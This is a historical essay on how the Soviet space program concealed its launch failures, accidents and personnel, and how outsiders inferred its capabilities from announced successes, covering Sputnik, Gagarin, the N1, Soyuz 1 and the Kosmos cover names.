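# Soviet space secrecy, hidden failures and the assessment of opaque AI programs

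## The Soviet space program and the contest for prestige

From 1957 on, the Soviet space program put satellites, animals and people into orbit and sent probes to the Moon and the planets. In its first decade it achieved most of the firsts in spaceflight. Andrews and Siddiqi (2011), in *Space Exploration in the Soviet Context*, count among them the dog Laika's flight, the first probe to hit the Moon, the first photographs of its far side, the first human spaceflight (Yuri Gagarin's, in April 1961) and the first by a woman. The Soviet Union also raced the United States to land people on the Moon, but its giant Moon rocket, the N1, failed on all four of its launches. After American astronauts walked on the Moon in July 1969, Soviet officials maintained that their country had never been in the race. The newspaper *Izvestiia* broke the silence about the N1 only in August 1989, as the historian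 Asif Siddiqi (2014) recounts in *Fighting Each Other*.

The Soviet government announced its successes in space and kept quiet about most of its failures. Outsiders could correctly conclude from the announced record that the Soviets had an early lead in lifting power. In the late 1950s, Soviet rockets could put much heavier loads into orbit than American rockets could. Outsiders found it far harder to judge how often those rockets failed, how many there were, whether anyone had a plan for them, and how long the lead would last.

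### A missile sized for a heavy bomb

The Soviet lead began with a weapon, the R-7, the world's first intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM). Its size was close to an accident, because it was set to carry a bomb that the physicist Andrei Sakharov sketched but nobody ever built. According to Siddiqi (2000), in *Challenge to Apollo*, the designers first had in mind a missile that would carry a three-ton nuclear charge over 8,500 kilometers. In August 1953 Soviet physicists exploded their first thermonuclear device, and the leadership wanted a bomb of that type on the missile. Vyacheslav Malyshev, the minister responsible for nuclear weapons, asked Sakharov for a quick report on a second-generation device and took a rough weight from it. In October he told the rocket engineers that they must lift six tons, or at least five. They answered that their design could lift about three. In November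 the party leadership settled on a payload of between five and a half and six tons, and the engineers started their design over.

On 20 May 1954 the government ordered full development of the R-7. The finished rocket had four boosters clustered around a central core, weighed about 270 tons at launch and produced nearly 400 tons of thrust. Large single combustion chambers had burned unstably in tests, so each main engine had four smaller chambers fed by one pump.

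The R-7 missile was a poor weapon. One of its propellants was liquid oxygen, which boils away at ordinary temperatures, and crews needed eight to ten hours at best to fuel a missile. The launch pads cost so much that an early proposal for about fifty was cut to four, one of them for space launches. These problems mattered little to Sergei Korolev, who ran the project and had wanted to reach orbit since the 1930s.

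Six days after the order of May 1954, Korolev sent the government a proposal for a satellite. Siddiqi describes what followed in *Korolev, Sputnik, and The International Geophysical Year*. In January 1956, after the United States had announced a satellite of its own, the government approved a scientific observatory of 1,000 to 1,400 kilograms. By the end of that year the observatory was late, and the R-7's engines were less efficient than the observatory required. Korolev also believed, wrongly, that the Americans had tried and failed to launch a satellite in September 1956, even though the American program was open. This mistake made him hurry. He put the observatory aside for an 83.6-kilogram metal sphere with two radio transmitters, and launched it on 4 October 1957.

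### Why the weight of a satellite mattered

A satellite in low orbit has to travel at about eight kilometers per second. A warhead aimed at another continent needs somewhat less speed, so the same rocket can carry a good deal more weight as a missile. By early 1958 the R-7 could put at most 1.4 tons into low orbit, but its designers had meant it to carry a warhead of at least 5.5 tons. Anyone who knew the weight of a Soviet satellite therefore had a minimum for the weight of the bomb that the same rocket could deliver. Sputnik weighed roughly eight times as much as the satellite the Americans were preparing under the name Vanguard. The observatory that Korolev had put aside was launched in May 1958 and weighed more than 1,300 kilograms, compared with 14 for the first American satellite, launched that January.

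American officials connected Sputnik to Soviet missiles within days. At a meeting on 10 October, Allen Dulles, the director of central intelligence, put the satellite's weight at 165 to 185 pounds (National Security Council, 1957). President Eisenhower passed on a remark that someone had misplaced a decimal point, but nobody pursued it. Donald Quarles, the deputy secretary of defense, pointed out that the Soviets had made their satellite program part of their missile program, while the Americans had kept the two apart and used separate rockets. He concluded that the Soviets were better at long-range rocketry than his government had believed. According to the Eisenhower Library's *Sputnik and Space Race*, the public widely believed that a country able to launch a satellite could probably land nuclear missiles on American soil.

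On 27 August 1957 TASS, the Soviet state news agency, had already announced a successful ICBM test, but most of the American press ignored or dismissed the claim. Sputnik was harder to dismiss because people could check it. A Soviet radio magazine had published the frequencies in advance, and amateurs around the world picked up the signal. This confirmation also made people more willing to believe Soviet claims that nobody could check. Less than two weeks after the launch, the United States Information Agency finished an informal survey, *World Opinion and the Soviet Satellite* (1957), in which analysts judged that Soviet propaganda in general had become much more believable.

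That was more credit than the evidence justified. A warhead has to survive re-entry and hit a target, and launching a satellite demonstrates neither ability. A single launch also doesn't show how many missiles are ready to fire. The belief in a "missile gap", a large Soviet lead in long-range missiles, grew because people inferred more than the launches showed, and no such lead existed.

Moscow was slow to recognize the propaganda value of Sputnik. Khrushchev, by his own account, congratulated the engineers and went to bed, and *Pravda* gave the first report no great prominence. Five days after the launch, the paper was celebrating a victory in the worldwide competition with capitalism. In Washington, Dulles thought the campaign was aimed above all at the underdeveloped nations, as evidence that the communist system worked. Arthur Larson, who headed the U.S. Information Agency, warned the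 National Security Council that repeated defeats like this would do enormous cumulative damage. He asked whether the United States had plans to achieve a first of its own, such as putting a man in orbit or reaching the Moon. Eisenhower rejected the idea of trying to outdo the Soviets in every field. The contest also kept its military meaning. Barry (1996), in *The Missile Design Bureaux and Soviet Manned Space Policy*, notes that in 1961 Khrushchev regularly reminded audiences that an ICBM had carried the cosmonauts and that a nuclear weapon could easily replace the capsule.

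### The people and the institutions

Nikita Khrushchev led the Communist Party from 1953 and also the government from 1958. He associated himself closely with the cosmonauts and their flights. His colleagues removed him on 14 October 1964, and Leonid Brezhnev took over the party. All four N1 launches, and the decision to hide them, came under Brezhnev.

Korolev ran OKB-1, near Moscow, the leading design bureau in the field. A design bureau was an engineering organization under a chief designer, in many ways like a large aerospace company but owned by the state, with the armed forces as its main customer. Valentin Glushko headed another, OKB-456, which built the R-7's main engines. He and Korolev had both been prisoners in Stalin's camps, and they later fell out over the choice of propellants. Vladimir Chelomei, a missile designer with his own bureau, was challenging Korolev's dominance of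 spaceflight by 1961. Vasily Mishin, Korolev's first deputy, did as much as anyone to shape the R-7. He took over OKB-1, including its N1 project, when Korolev died in January 1966. Yuri Mozzhorin directed the missile industry's main research institute from 1961 and helped vet press coverage of space.

Almost none of these men were publicly identified. *Soviet Rocket Man was Known in the West* (Siddiqi, 2008) points out that Korolev could still appear under his own name in September 1957. After Sputnik, the newspapers referred to him only as a chief designer, and he wrote for *Pravda* as "Professor K. Sergeyev". Khrushchev said that the country's security and the engineers' lives depended on their anonymity.

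Mstislav Keldysh was the exception, but only partly. He was an applied mathematician, president of the Academy of Sciences from 1961, and one of the best-known representatives of Soviet science, but he put much of his energy into weapons work that nobody mentioned. The Academy was the program's public face. Barry found that in the 1960s Soviet publications connected only three institutions with spaceflight: the Party, the Academy and an unexplained "State Commission". The commission did exist, as a temporary group of officials and designers who approved and oversaw a particular launch.

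The defense ministries controlled the design bureaus and factories that did the work, a Military-Industrial Commission coordinated the ministries, and missile troops launched every spacecraft. The Academy, Siddiqi writes, was hardly involved in either Sputnik or Gagarin's flight, though its scientists helped plan the instruments for the heavier satellite that Korolev postponed. Foreigners who judged the program by its public representatives could easily mistake who was in charge. In August 1955 Leonid Sedov, chairman of an Academy commission on space travel, told some fifty journalists in Copenhagen that a Soviet satellite was possible within two years. His commission had almost no influence over the program, though his forecast was off by only two months.

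Siddiqi found that the Soviet Union still had no overall space policy in 1959. American analysts had a different impression. In a National Intelligence Estimate of the late 1950s, a formal joint forecast by the U.S. intelligence agencies, they reasoned that the Soviets must have given space exploration very high priority because they had taken hardware from the missile program for it. Korolev and Keldysh had been writing to the Soviet leadership since 1957 to ask for a space policy. In May 1959 they proposed a central institute for spacecraft, separate from the missile industry, and seven specialized institutes. The government responded that December with a decree on short-term goals and an advisory council at the Academy. The military paid for most of the program and had little interest in going to the planets.

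The United States competed for prestige in the open, though it too kept its reconnaissance satellites secret. In 1958 Congress created the National Aeronautics and Space Administration (NASA), a single civilian agency with a public budget and named managers, which launched its rockets in front of reporters. This openness exposed failures even before NASA existed. In December 1957 the first attempt to launch a Vanguard satellite ended in a fireball on the pad, and newspapers around the world ran the pictures. The Soviet R-7 had failed three times that summer, but the press did not report it.

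### The announced record and the later one

Much of what fills the last column below came out only after 1988, when Soviet censorship gave way and archives began to open.

| Date | Announced at the time | Known only later |
|---|---|---|
| May–August 1957 | One successful ICBM test | Three failed R-7 launches before it |
| 4 October 1957 | Sputnik, once it was safely in orbit | Engine trouble that almost stopped the launch |
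| September 1958–April 1960 | Three successful Moon probes | Six failed launches of Moon probes |
| October 1960 | Nothing about the accident | An R-16 missile exploded on its pad and killed nearly 90 people |
| 12 April 1961 | Gagarin's flight, as a triumph of Soviet science | The defense industry's and missile troops' control of the flight |
| 1962 | Khrushchev's denial of any program to send people to the Moon | Government approval, in June 1960, of work on the N1 |
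| January 1966 | Korolev's name, in his obituaries | The name of his successor, Mishin |
| April 1967 | Vladimir Komarov's death in Soyuz 1 | Serious faults in every earlier test flight of the ship |
| February 1969–November 1972 | Nothing | Four N1 launches, all failures |
| Late 1969 | Brezhnev's statement that space stations were the next step | A change of course after the Moon projects had failed |
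| 1974–1976 | Nothing | Suspension, then cancellation, of the N1 |

The gap between announced and actual results is easiest to measure for the Moon probes. An observer in 1960 who relied on Soviet announcements would have counted three probes and three successes, but the launcher had failed in six of nine attempts. The same observer would still have been right to conclude from the three announced flights that the Soviets had a more powerful rocket than any the Americans were flying. The launcher could lift about four and a half tons into low orbit, and with a slightly stronger upper stage it carried Gagarin in 1961.

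## How failures were kept out of public view

The Soviet press named only three of the nine Moon probes because every statement on spaceflight had to pass several offices before publication, and those offices released nothing about rockets that fell short of orbit. This practice began before the first satellite. In August 1955 the Presidium, the party's ruling committee, backed a satellite project and almost immediately discussed what to tell the world. Ten days later it approved a text, with help from Mikhail Suslov, a leading party ideologist. Siddiqi recounts this history in a chapter of *Into the Cosmos* (Andrews and Siddiqi, 2011). In its communiqué of 5 October 1957, TASS published extensive data on Sputnik's path, some praise for Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, the late Russian pioneer of spaceflight theory, and a few lines about the future, but did not disclose who had built the satellite,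 what rocket had carried it, where the rocket had taken off or who had decided to launch it.

### From the launch site to the newspaper

In the months after Sputnik, the procedure for issuing public statements was still loose. Senior scientists and engineers wrote the statements, censors at the Academy of Sciences and the publishing houses reviewed them, and Glavlit, the main Soviet censorship agency, usually deferred to those censors. Thousands of young people wrote to the Academy to volunteer for space because they thought it ran the program. Their letters ended up at NII-4, a military institute outside Moscow that studied the use of nuclear missiles in war. NII-4 became the program's press office more through confusion than by design. Its deputy director, Yuri Mozzhorin, drafted the TASS communiqués and kept doing so after he moved to the industry's main research institute in 1961.

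By the late 1960s, announcements followed a set procedure. A press group attached to the State Commission for the flight drafted the text. Mozzhorin's group, which had an office in the main TASS building in Moscow, then checked that it was technically correct, broke no secrecy rule and contradicted no government decree. He and his colleague Anatolii Eremenko also reviewed every book, poster, postage stamp and museum label about space. The Military-Industrial Commission, which supervised the arms industry, had to approve the communiqué on every space event, however routine. Glavlit coordinated the clearance, and TASS sent out the text.

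Glavlit, the Soviet censorship agency, had expected a larger role in controlling what was published about spaceflight. Founded in 1922, it answered directly to the Council of Ministers and worked from secret lists of forbidden subjects. By the late 1920s these lists covered accidents and disasters of every kind, as well as suicides and crime and unemployment figures. In July 1967 the heads of the space industry proposed that a commission of their own experts, formally attached to Glavlit, approve everything the media published on spaceflight. Glavlit objected because the industry's own officials would run the commission, but it was overruled. A government decree of 1 July 1968 gave the work to Mozzhorin's staff, who belonged to the space program and now decided what the public could know about its failures.

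The party's Central Committee also approved a few journalists, usually one for each major newspaper or broadcaster, to visit secret sites and meet people whose names were secret. In return, the journalists wrote what the censors wanted. *Propaganda of Soviet space achievements in the 1960s and 1970s* (Komissarov, 2023) describes promoting Soviet science as one of the most important tasks of popular science magazines in these decades. Secrecy made this hard to do well. Mozzhorin later described the newspaper articles as "sugary streams of enthusiastic text". The program's leaders complained that the articles promoted it badly, although they had helped to impose the secrecy rules.

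Fear made the censors stricter than the rules required. In 1967 Mozzhorin approved an article in which Vladimir Tolubko, a senior commander of the missile troops, mentioned that military officers operated the program's facilities. American newspapers reported this immediately. The defense minister, Andrei Grechko, demanded an investigation, several people were reprimanded, and Mozzhorin nearly lost his post. Soviet leaders also decided small questions themselves. They agreed in February 1964 to exchange space exhibits with the United States, then took about a year and a half to decide what foreigners could see of Vostok, the type of spacecraft in which Gagarin had flown.

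### Three texts for Gagarin's flight

The preparations for the April 1961 launch show how officials applied the procedure when the outcome was uncertain. The rocket had failed in eight of its sixteen earlier launches with this kind of upper stage. On 29 March the leading members of the State Commission drafted a request to the party leadership for permission to launch a man. In a passage Siddiqi quotes in *Challenge to Apollo*, they recommended that TASS announce the flight as soon as the ship was in orbit. They reasoned that if the cosmonaut came down in the wrong place, an early announcement would speed up his rescue and keep a foreign government from treating him as a spy. They recommended an announcement even if the ship fell short of orbit and landed in the ocean.

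At the same meeting, the representative of the KGB, the security service, wanted the ship to carry an explosive charge, as earlier test ships had, so that no foreigner could recover it intact. Everyone else opposed him, and he gave way. On 3 April the Presidium approved the launch and the plan for announcing it.

Mozzhorin's institute then wrote three communiqués and sent them in sealed envelopes to TASS, the radio and television. The first announced a success, with blanks for the orbital details, which the editors would receive by telephone. The second, which was very short, was for use if the cosmonaut died. The third was an appeal to other governments to help find him and send him home if he landed abroad or at sea. On a signal from the flight's controllers, the editors were to open one envelope and destroy the other two.

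Gagarin took off at 9:07 Moscow time on 12 April. Once the controllers knew his orbit, they telephoned the figures to Moscow, but TASS was slow and did not announce the flight until 55 minutes after the launch. Gagarin was still in orbit, and the engine that had to bring him down would not fire for about another twenty minutes. The Soviet government had therefore made the flight public before it knew whether he would survive. It had also prepared a text in case he died, though nobody can say whether it would have released it. It prepared nothing of the kind for rockets without people on board.

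The announcement was true but left out the launch site and the rocket, and later statements hid two more facts about the flight. After the braking engine fired, the equipment section failed to separate from Gagarin's capsule, and the two tumbled together for about ten minutes. His account of this stayed secret until 1991. He had also ejected from the capsule and landed under his own parachute. The rules for aviation records required a pilot to land in his craft, so Soviet officials had Gagarin lie at press conferences about how he had landed. The first clear admission came in 1971, when nobody was likely to dispute the record.

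### What readers could see

Siddiqi (in Andrews and Siddiqi) finds three practices behind the published accounts. Officials removed chance and failure from the story, showed the public only a few people and objects, and kept to one fixed chronicle of events.

Two flights in December 1960 show how Soviet officials hid failures. On 1 December an early version of Vostok went into orbit with two dogs. Its braking engine fired too briefly, and the capsule was going to land outside Soviet territory, so its explosive charge destroyed it with the dogs inside. The press reported that the capsule had descended at the wrong angle and burned up. On 22 December the next ship failed to reach orbit and landed in a remote part of Siberia, where a search party rescued both dogs. Korolev asked for an announcement, but the State Commission refused. Moscow had to account for the first ship because foreign trackers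 could follow it. The second never reached an orbit they could track, and the press printed nothing about it, even though the dogs had survived.

The policy of reporting only successes also covered plans, because a published plan could fall behind schedule. Officials did not announce flights in advance, and when a flight ended early, TASS reported that it had lasted as long as intended. After the automatic orientation system failed on Voskhod 2 in 1965, one of the cosmonauts had to tell reporters that the crew had been delighted to steer by hand.

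A government decree forbade the leading designers to speak or write for the public under their own names. Some wrote under pseudonyms, and readers could not tell whether a given author existed. After Gagarin's flight the government honored 6,938 people for their work on it, but the press named only seven. Six were senior party or government officials, and the seventh was Keldysh, who had become president of the Academy a month earlier. When Gagarin rode into Moscow in triumph, Korolev followed several cars behind and wore no medals, so that foreign agents would not notice him.

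The Central Committee replaced the designers in public with members of the Academy who had little or nothing to do with the flights. One of them, Anatoly Blagonravov, traveled to so many congresses that foreigners took him for a leader of the program. These spokesmen avoided questions about the rockets by either keeping to generalities or going into great detail about scientific experiments. The cosmonauts were hardly freer to speak, despite their fame. They could not describe their ships, appear in photographs with them, or mention colleagues who had not yet flown. When reporters at a press conference asked Gagarin when the next flight would be, he replied that it would take place when it was necessary. The journalist Yaroslav Golovanov wrote in his diary that the most interesting thing he had learned there was Gagarin's weight, 69.5 kilograms.

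When the censors could not avoid showing something, they often altered it. Retouchers painted Grigory Nelyubov, a cosmonaut in training, out of a photograph of Gagarin. At an air show in July 1961, the authorities exhibited a Vostok with a tail fin that the real ship did not have. The painter Andrei Sokolov had no access to secret equipment, so he had to imagine the rockets he painted. The censors once banned one of his pictures without giving a reason, and he learned years later that it had been too accurate.

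Soviet officials also gave a false name for the launch site. To register Gagarin's flight as a world record, they had to state where it began, and they would not name Tyura-Tam, the missile range in Kazakhstan. Two junior officers looked at a map and chose Baikonur, a small town about 300 kilometers away (370 by another account). Western observers soon worked out the true position from tracking data, but the Soviet media kept to the false one for more than two decades. Siddiqi concludes that officials were mainly deceiving their own citizens, who were supposed to think of the program as entirely peaceful. Residents of the real Baikonur took advantage of the deception by ordering cement, timber and other scarce materials from Moscow, and received large quantities until somebody noticed.

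The fixed chronicle had to show a few faultless heroes and a steady advance, with the Soviet Union always ahead. Its makers refilmed scenes when the original footage was missing or untidy. After Gagarin's flight, Korolev repeated for the camera what he had said during the launch. Gagarin's farewell speech at the foot of the rocket, which documentaries still use, was recorded earlier in Moscow. The chronicle continued after the Soviet Union had lost its lead. In the early 1980s more than 300 authors wrote entries for an encyclopedia of spaceflight, and Mozzhorin objected that many gave Western achievements too much credit. Valentin Glushko, the engine designer, answered that an honest account would do more for the Soviet reputation. The dispute reached members of the Politburo, the party's top body. The book came out in 1985, three years late, with the American entries cut and the Soviet ones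 enlarged.

### Why so much was secret

Military security explains much of the secrecy. Until the mid-1960s, the main purpose of the bureau that built Sputnik and Vostok was to build missiles. A decree of July 1955 gave each workplace in the missile industry a deputy director for secrecy and brought in the KGB to help. Any state with such weapons would have hidden their design and their bases. But military security does not explain why officials hid the fact that Gagarin had landed by parachute, which was of no use to an enemy, or why they kept using a false name for the launch site at Tyura-Tam after American observers had located it.

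National prestige explains much of the rest of the secrecy. Soviet officials wanted foreigners to see a country where technology worked and the leadership was in control. "Secrecy was necessary so that no one would overtake us," said Golovanov, who spent his career writing about the program. When others did overtake them, he said, they kept the secrecy so that no one would know. The evidence fits both parts of his remark. In the early 1960s, people who knew little about the program could imagine that it was capable of anything. In May 1969, the cosmonaut Vladimir Shatalov was asked in Japan about the program's poor results, and General Nikolai Kamanin, who supervised the cosmonauts, complained in his diary that they could not speak openly about their failures.

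Secrecy also protected the people who practiced it. The defense industry received enormous sums while ordinary citizens went short, but it was hard to criticize because nobody could discuss it. Secrecy shielded designers from their rivals and ministers, who could not easily question work they knew little about.

By the 1960s, much of the secrecy was habit, because Soviet offices had always worked that way. In 1927 the government had replaced the names of its defense factories with numbers, and the design bureaus still had numbers forty years later. A top-secret decree that Stalin signed in 1948 banned the disclosure of so much information that officials wrote in to ask what they were still allowed to say. When the ministries gave the bureaus names, they chose dull ones such as Central Design Bureau of Machine Building and forbade employees to use them in public.

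Siddiqi considers the space program's place in the arms industry the most important cause of its secrecy, though he also finds that the secrecy went far beyond any military need. The same rules covered a new missile, a broken parachute and the hiring of cleaners, so outsiders could not infer from the secrecy alone that something important lay behind it.

### The R-16 explosion and the death of Bondarenko

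The worst accident of the period involved the R-16, a missile meant to replace the clumsy R-7 as a weapon. Its designer, Mikhail Yangel, brought it to the pad for its first launch in October 1960. When fuel leaked on the evening of the 23rd, the State Commission ordered repairs while the rocket was still fully fueled. On the 24th, half an hour before the planned launch, about 200 people were still near the pad, including Marshal Mitrofan Nedelin, the commander of the missile troops, who had dismissed suggestions that he leave. A faulty command from the control system started the second-stage engine, which burned through into the full tanks below. Yangel survived because he had gone into a bunker to smoke.

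Published counts of the dead range from about 90 to 165, and Siddiqi gives 126. The counts vary partly because the fire left so little of the victims' bodies. Four days later, investigators had identified 74 of the dead, and they recognized Nedelin only by a medal. The government announced that he had died in an aircraft accident and kept to this story until early 1989. Survivors could not speak of the explosion until 1990. The explosion did not directly involve the cosmonauts, but Nedelin had also chaired the State Commission for Vostok, and many of the same organizations worked on both projects. A secret decree issued less than two weeks before the explosion had called for a human flight that December. The explosion halted work for more than two weeks and made that date impossible, but the public did not know that a flight had been planned for December or why it was delayed.

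Five months later a cosmonaut died on the ground. Valentin Bondarenko, who was 24 and the youngest of the twenty men in training, was spending fifteen days alone in a sealed, low-pressure chamber in Moscow, breathing air that was half oxygen. On 23 March 1961, the tenth day, he removed some medical sensors, cleaned his skin with cotton wool soaked in alcohol, and threw the cotton away without looking. It landed on a hot plate and caught fire. The high oxygen level helped the fire spread to his woolen suit, and the doctor on duty needed several minutes to open the door. Bondarenko died eight hours later, less than three weeks before Gagarin's flight. His widow received a special pension. The public first learned of him in 1986, from the newspaper *Izvestiia*.

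There is little reason to think that news of Bondarenko's death would have saved the three American astronauts who died in January 1967 in a fire in a capsule filled with pure oxygen. American researchers had already seen fires in their own oxygen-rich test chambers, including one that killed two Navy divers in 1965, but the capsule's design did not reflect what they had learned.

### Moon probes, planetary probes and the name Kosmos

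Launch failures were far more common than fatal accidents, and easier to hide. The first Soviet Moon probe took off on 23 September 1958, and its rocket shook itself apart and exploded after 92 seconds, according to Gizmodo's *The Soviet Union's Luna E-1 No. 1 (1958)*. *Beyond Earth* (Siddiqi, 2018), a chronicle of deep-space missions, uses square brackets for probes that never received a public name. Three such Soviet entries come before Luna 1, the first announced probe, and another follows it. Luna 1, launched on 2 January 1959, was supposed to hit the Moon but missed it by at least 5,000 kilometers, according to RussianSpaceWeb. Soviet announcements celebrated it as the first artificial planet of the Sun.

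The next series of probes was built to land softly on the Moon, and it did much worse.

| Period and purpose | Attempts | Announced as Moon probes | Announced as Kosmos satellites | Not announced | Reached their goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 1958–April 1960: to hit or photograph the Moon | 9 | 3 | 0 | 6 | 2 |
| January 1963–January 1966: to land softly | 12 | 6 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| March–December 1966: to orbit or land | 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 4 |

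Some of the failures in the second row were public. Once a probe was on its way to the Moon, foreign observatories could follow it, so the Soviets gave it a name and had to report something about the outcome. Lunas 4 to 8 all missed or crashed, and TASS described the crashes as flights that had supplied useful information for a landing system. Luna 9 succeeded in early 1966. A CIA review of October 1967, which The Space Review's *The spooks and the Sputniks* summarizes, listed all five failures and called the Soviets "surprisingly slow" to correct the faults. A careful reader could have concluded as much from newspapers alone, but would not have learned that the Soviets had made six more attempts in the same three years.

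The public record of planetary probes was even thinner. Between October 1960 and November 1962, the Soviet Union launched ten toward Venus or Mars but announced only two as planetary probes, Venera 1 and Mars 1. Both stopped transmitting before they arrived. The first attempt at Mars, in October 1960, lasted about five minutes. According to *Deep Space Chronicle*, a NASA history, violent vibrations upset a gyroscope, the rocket drifted off course, and the third-stage engine shut down. A week before the launch, engineers had removed the camera and another instrument to save weight.

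Probes that reached Earth orbit and then failed to leave it were hard to hide, because foreign radar could see them. In February 1961 the Soviets called one of these, a Venus probe, a "heavy satellite" and claimed success. They left several others unannounced in 1962 and early 1963, although American trackers had detected them. In March 1962 they had begun to use the name Kosmos, with a number, for satellites that they described only as scientific. The name covered real research satellites, reconnaissance satellites, and test flights of new spacecraft without a crew. From late 1963 the Soviets also hid stranded Moon and Venus probes in the series by giving them the next Kosmos number. Kosmos 60, in March 1965, was a failed lunar lander, and Kosmos 111, a year later, was meant to orbit the Moon.

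A Kosmos announcement usually gave the correct date and orbit but concealed the purpose of the launch. Analysts with tracking equipment could sometimes guess the purpose from the orbit and launch time. Newspaper readers could not tell a failed probe from the scores of satellites that had worked.

### Soyuz 1

The authorities could hide less when a flight carried a crew. Since Gagarin's flight, they had announced every human flight as soon as the ship was in orbit, so the world already knew the cosmonaut's name if something later went wrong. On 23 April 1967 Vladimir Komarov took off in the first piloted Soyuz, the ship that was to replace Vostok and its successor, Voskhod. One of its two solar panels failed to open, leaving the ship short of power and hard to control. The State Commission cancelled the launch of a second Soyuz, whose crew of three would have met Komarov in orbit, and ordered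 him home. On 24 April his main parachute stayed in its container, his reserve parachute tangled, and the capsule hit the ground at high speed, killing him.

TASS announced Komarov's death the same day and blamed twisted parachute lines, and he received a state funeral on Red Square. Readers did not learn about the solar panel, the cancelled second ship or how badly the tests had gone. The first uncrewed Soyuz, in November 1966, had lost control in orbit and had to be blown up. The second exploded on its pad in December. The third came down in February 1967 with a hole burned through its heat shield and sank in the Aral Sea. The press had presented the first and third as Kosmos 133 and Kosmos 140, and had not mentioned the second. The Soyuz had yet to complete a flight without serious trouble, but someone who knew only the announcements would have taken Komarov's death for an isolated parachute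 accident.

The United States also kept some information about this flight secret. The Space Review points out that when the CIA released its 1967 review around the fiftieth anniversary of Sputnik, it still withheld most of the passage on Komarov.

### Rumors abroad and concealment at home

Soviet secrecy about real deaths made it easy for people abroad to believe false reports of others. From 1959, Western newspapers printed stories that cosmonauts had died in space before Gagarin's flight. An Italian news agency gave names and dates for several supposed deaths between 1957 and 1959. Two brothers near Turin, Achille and Giovanni Battista Judica-Cordiglia, said they had picked up the voices of dying crews by radio. Days before Gagarin's launch, a rumor spread in Moscow that a test pilot, Vladimir Ilyushin, had already been in orbit and returned injured.

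The records opened since the late 1980s support none of these rumors. The air force chose its first cosmonauts in early 1960, after the supposed deaths reported by the Italian agency, and no spacecraft that could have carried a person flew until that May. Komarov's death is the first on a spaceflight for which there is any evidence. Bondarenko had died earlier, in training on the ground, and none of the rumors described what happened to him.

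Vostok's designers expected rumors of secret manned flights. In March 1961 they put a dummy in a spacesuit aboard a test flight and needed a voice to check the radio. They rejected a recorded countdown because foreign listeners would conclude that Russia had secretly launched a man. They also rejected a recording of a single singer, in case the West decided that the man had gone mad, and used a tape of a choir instead. After another test flight that month, villagers who had seen the dummy come down by parachute took it for a man and suspected that the recovery team meant to harm him. They backed off only after seeing for themselves that it was a dummy.

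The retouched photographs did lasting damage. Eight of the first twenty cosmonauts never flew, for reasons that included injuries and dismissals, and censors removed some of them from group pictures. Anyone who later found two versions of the same picture could see that a man was missing but not why. Amateur researchers abroad uncovered many of the program's secrets, as The Space Review notes in *Declassified documents offer a new perspective on Yuri Gagarin's flight*. But they relied on the same fragmentary evidence as the people spreading rumors, and it was hard to show who was right until the archives opened. Outsiders who trusted the Soviet announcements overestimated the program's reliability, while those who distrusted everything believed in crew deaths that never happened.

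The secrecy also kept people inside the program from knowing what their colleagues were doing. Factory workers made parts without being told their purpose, and employees in one department usually knew nothing about the next. Documents referred to Vostok as "object 11F63". Siddiqi writes in his chapter in Andrews and Siddiqi that designers routinely hid their plans from industrial managers and party leaders, or exaggerated their achievements to them, and that the system rewarded them for it. The officials who approved each communiqué knew much more than the public did, but they too depended on what the designers chose to tell them.

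## How the space firsts were chosen and staged

Most of the Soviet space firsts began when somebody noticed an opportunity, such as an anniversary, an American flight to beat, or a spacecraft that would soon be too old to use. Engineers then looked for something new they could do with hardware they already had. But Soviet newspapers presented the firsts as steps in a single plan.

### Sputnik 2 and a dog with no way back

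After the first Sputnik, Korolev sent his deputies to the seaside for their first holiday in years, but it did not last long. By most accounts, Khrushchev asked him for another satellite launch by 7 November 1957, the fortieth anniversary of the revolution, and Korolev suggested sending up a dog, though Siddiqi notes that accounts of the decision contradict each other. The official order came on 12 October, which left the engineers less than four weeks.

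The engineers had no time to design a new satellite. They took a container intended for one of the dogs the Soviets had been sending on short vertical flights, and above it they mounted a sphere like the first Sputnik to hold the radio and power supply. They left this payload attached to the rocket's core so they could use the core's telemetry system. The payload weighed 508 kilograms, about six times as much as the first Sputnik.

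The Soviets had neither the time nor the technology to bring Laika home. Doctors planned to put her to sleep with an automatic injection before her oxygen ran out. She reached orbit alive on 3 November 1957 but died when the cabin overheated. Siddiqi, writing in 2000, dates her death to the fourth day, while later reports put it within hours of the launch. He had seen people on the internet still arguing over whether she had suffocated, been poisoned or burned up.

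The satellite's instruments also picked up signs of a belt of radiation around the Earth. Soviet scientists were cautious about what the data meant, and the United States claimed the discovery a few months later, after the first American satellite returned the same evidence. Few people in the West suspected that the early Sputniks were improvised or one-off projects.

### Gagarin's parachute

Gagarin's flight was planned in advance. Konstantin Feoktistov, an engineer at OKB-1, had led the design of Vostok, and the designers and their State Commission had asked the party leadership for permission to fly.

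The designers made the capsule a sphere because they understood how a sphere behaves in the air. Its off-center weight also turned it the right way round during re-entry without thrusters. To save weight, they gave it a small parachute, so it hit the ground too hard for a passenger to stay inside. At about 7,000 meters the hatch flew off, and two seconds later the seat ejected Gagarin. He landed in a field near the Volga, where he had to assure a frightened woman and girl that he was a Soviet citizen.

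Vostok pilots normally landed by parachute, separately from their craft. The Fédération Aéronautique Internationale, which certifies flight records, required record-setting pilots to land in their craft, so an honest account would have given it grounds to refuse Gagarin's record. Officials therefore hid the parachute from both the federation and reporters. The secret nearly came out sixteen months later, when the cosmonaut Pavel Popovich told a press conference that he had landed beside his ship, like Titov and Gagarin.

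### Two ships in orbit

Gherman Titov flew for a full day in August 1961 and suffered from motion sickness. For the next flight, Dmitry Ustinov, who headed the Military-Industrial Commission, telephoned Korolev on 17 February 1962 and ordered him to launch two Vostoks in mid-March. Three days after the call, John Glenn became the first American in orbit. General Kamanin, who supervised the cosmonauts, believed that Khrushchev was behind the demand. He complained in his diary that the leaders had done nothing for almost half a year and now wanted an extremely complex mission in ten days.

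They did not get it, because reconnaissance satellite launches tied up the engineers and the launch site, and one of those launches failed on 1 June and badly damaged the pad. Andrian Nikolayev took off in Vostok 3 on 11 August, and Popovich followed in Vostok 4 a day later from the same pad.

A Vostok could not change its orbit, so the controllers launched the second ship as the first passed overhead, which brought the two within about five kilometers of each other. They then drifted about 850 kilometers apart. Korolev's plan for a flight around the Moon required ships to meet in orbit, and he needed to know whether a well-timed launch could bring them within twenty kilometers.

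The Soviets announced the close approach but did not explain how they had achieved it. The British astronomer Bernard Lovell called the flights the most remarkable development man had ever seen, and Western newspapers speculated that the ships might link up. Mishin, Korolev's deputy, said much later that Western experts had mistakenly concluded that Vostok already carried equipment for approaching another ship, and that the Soviets did not correct them.

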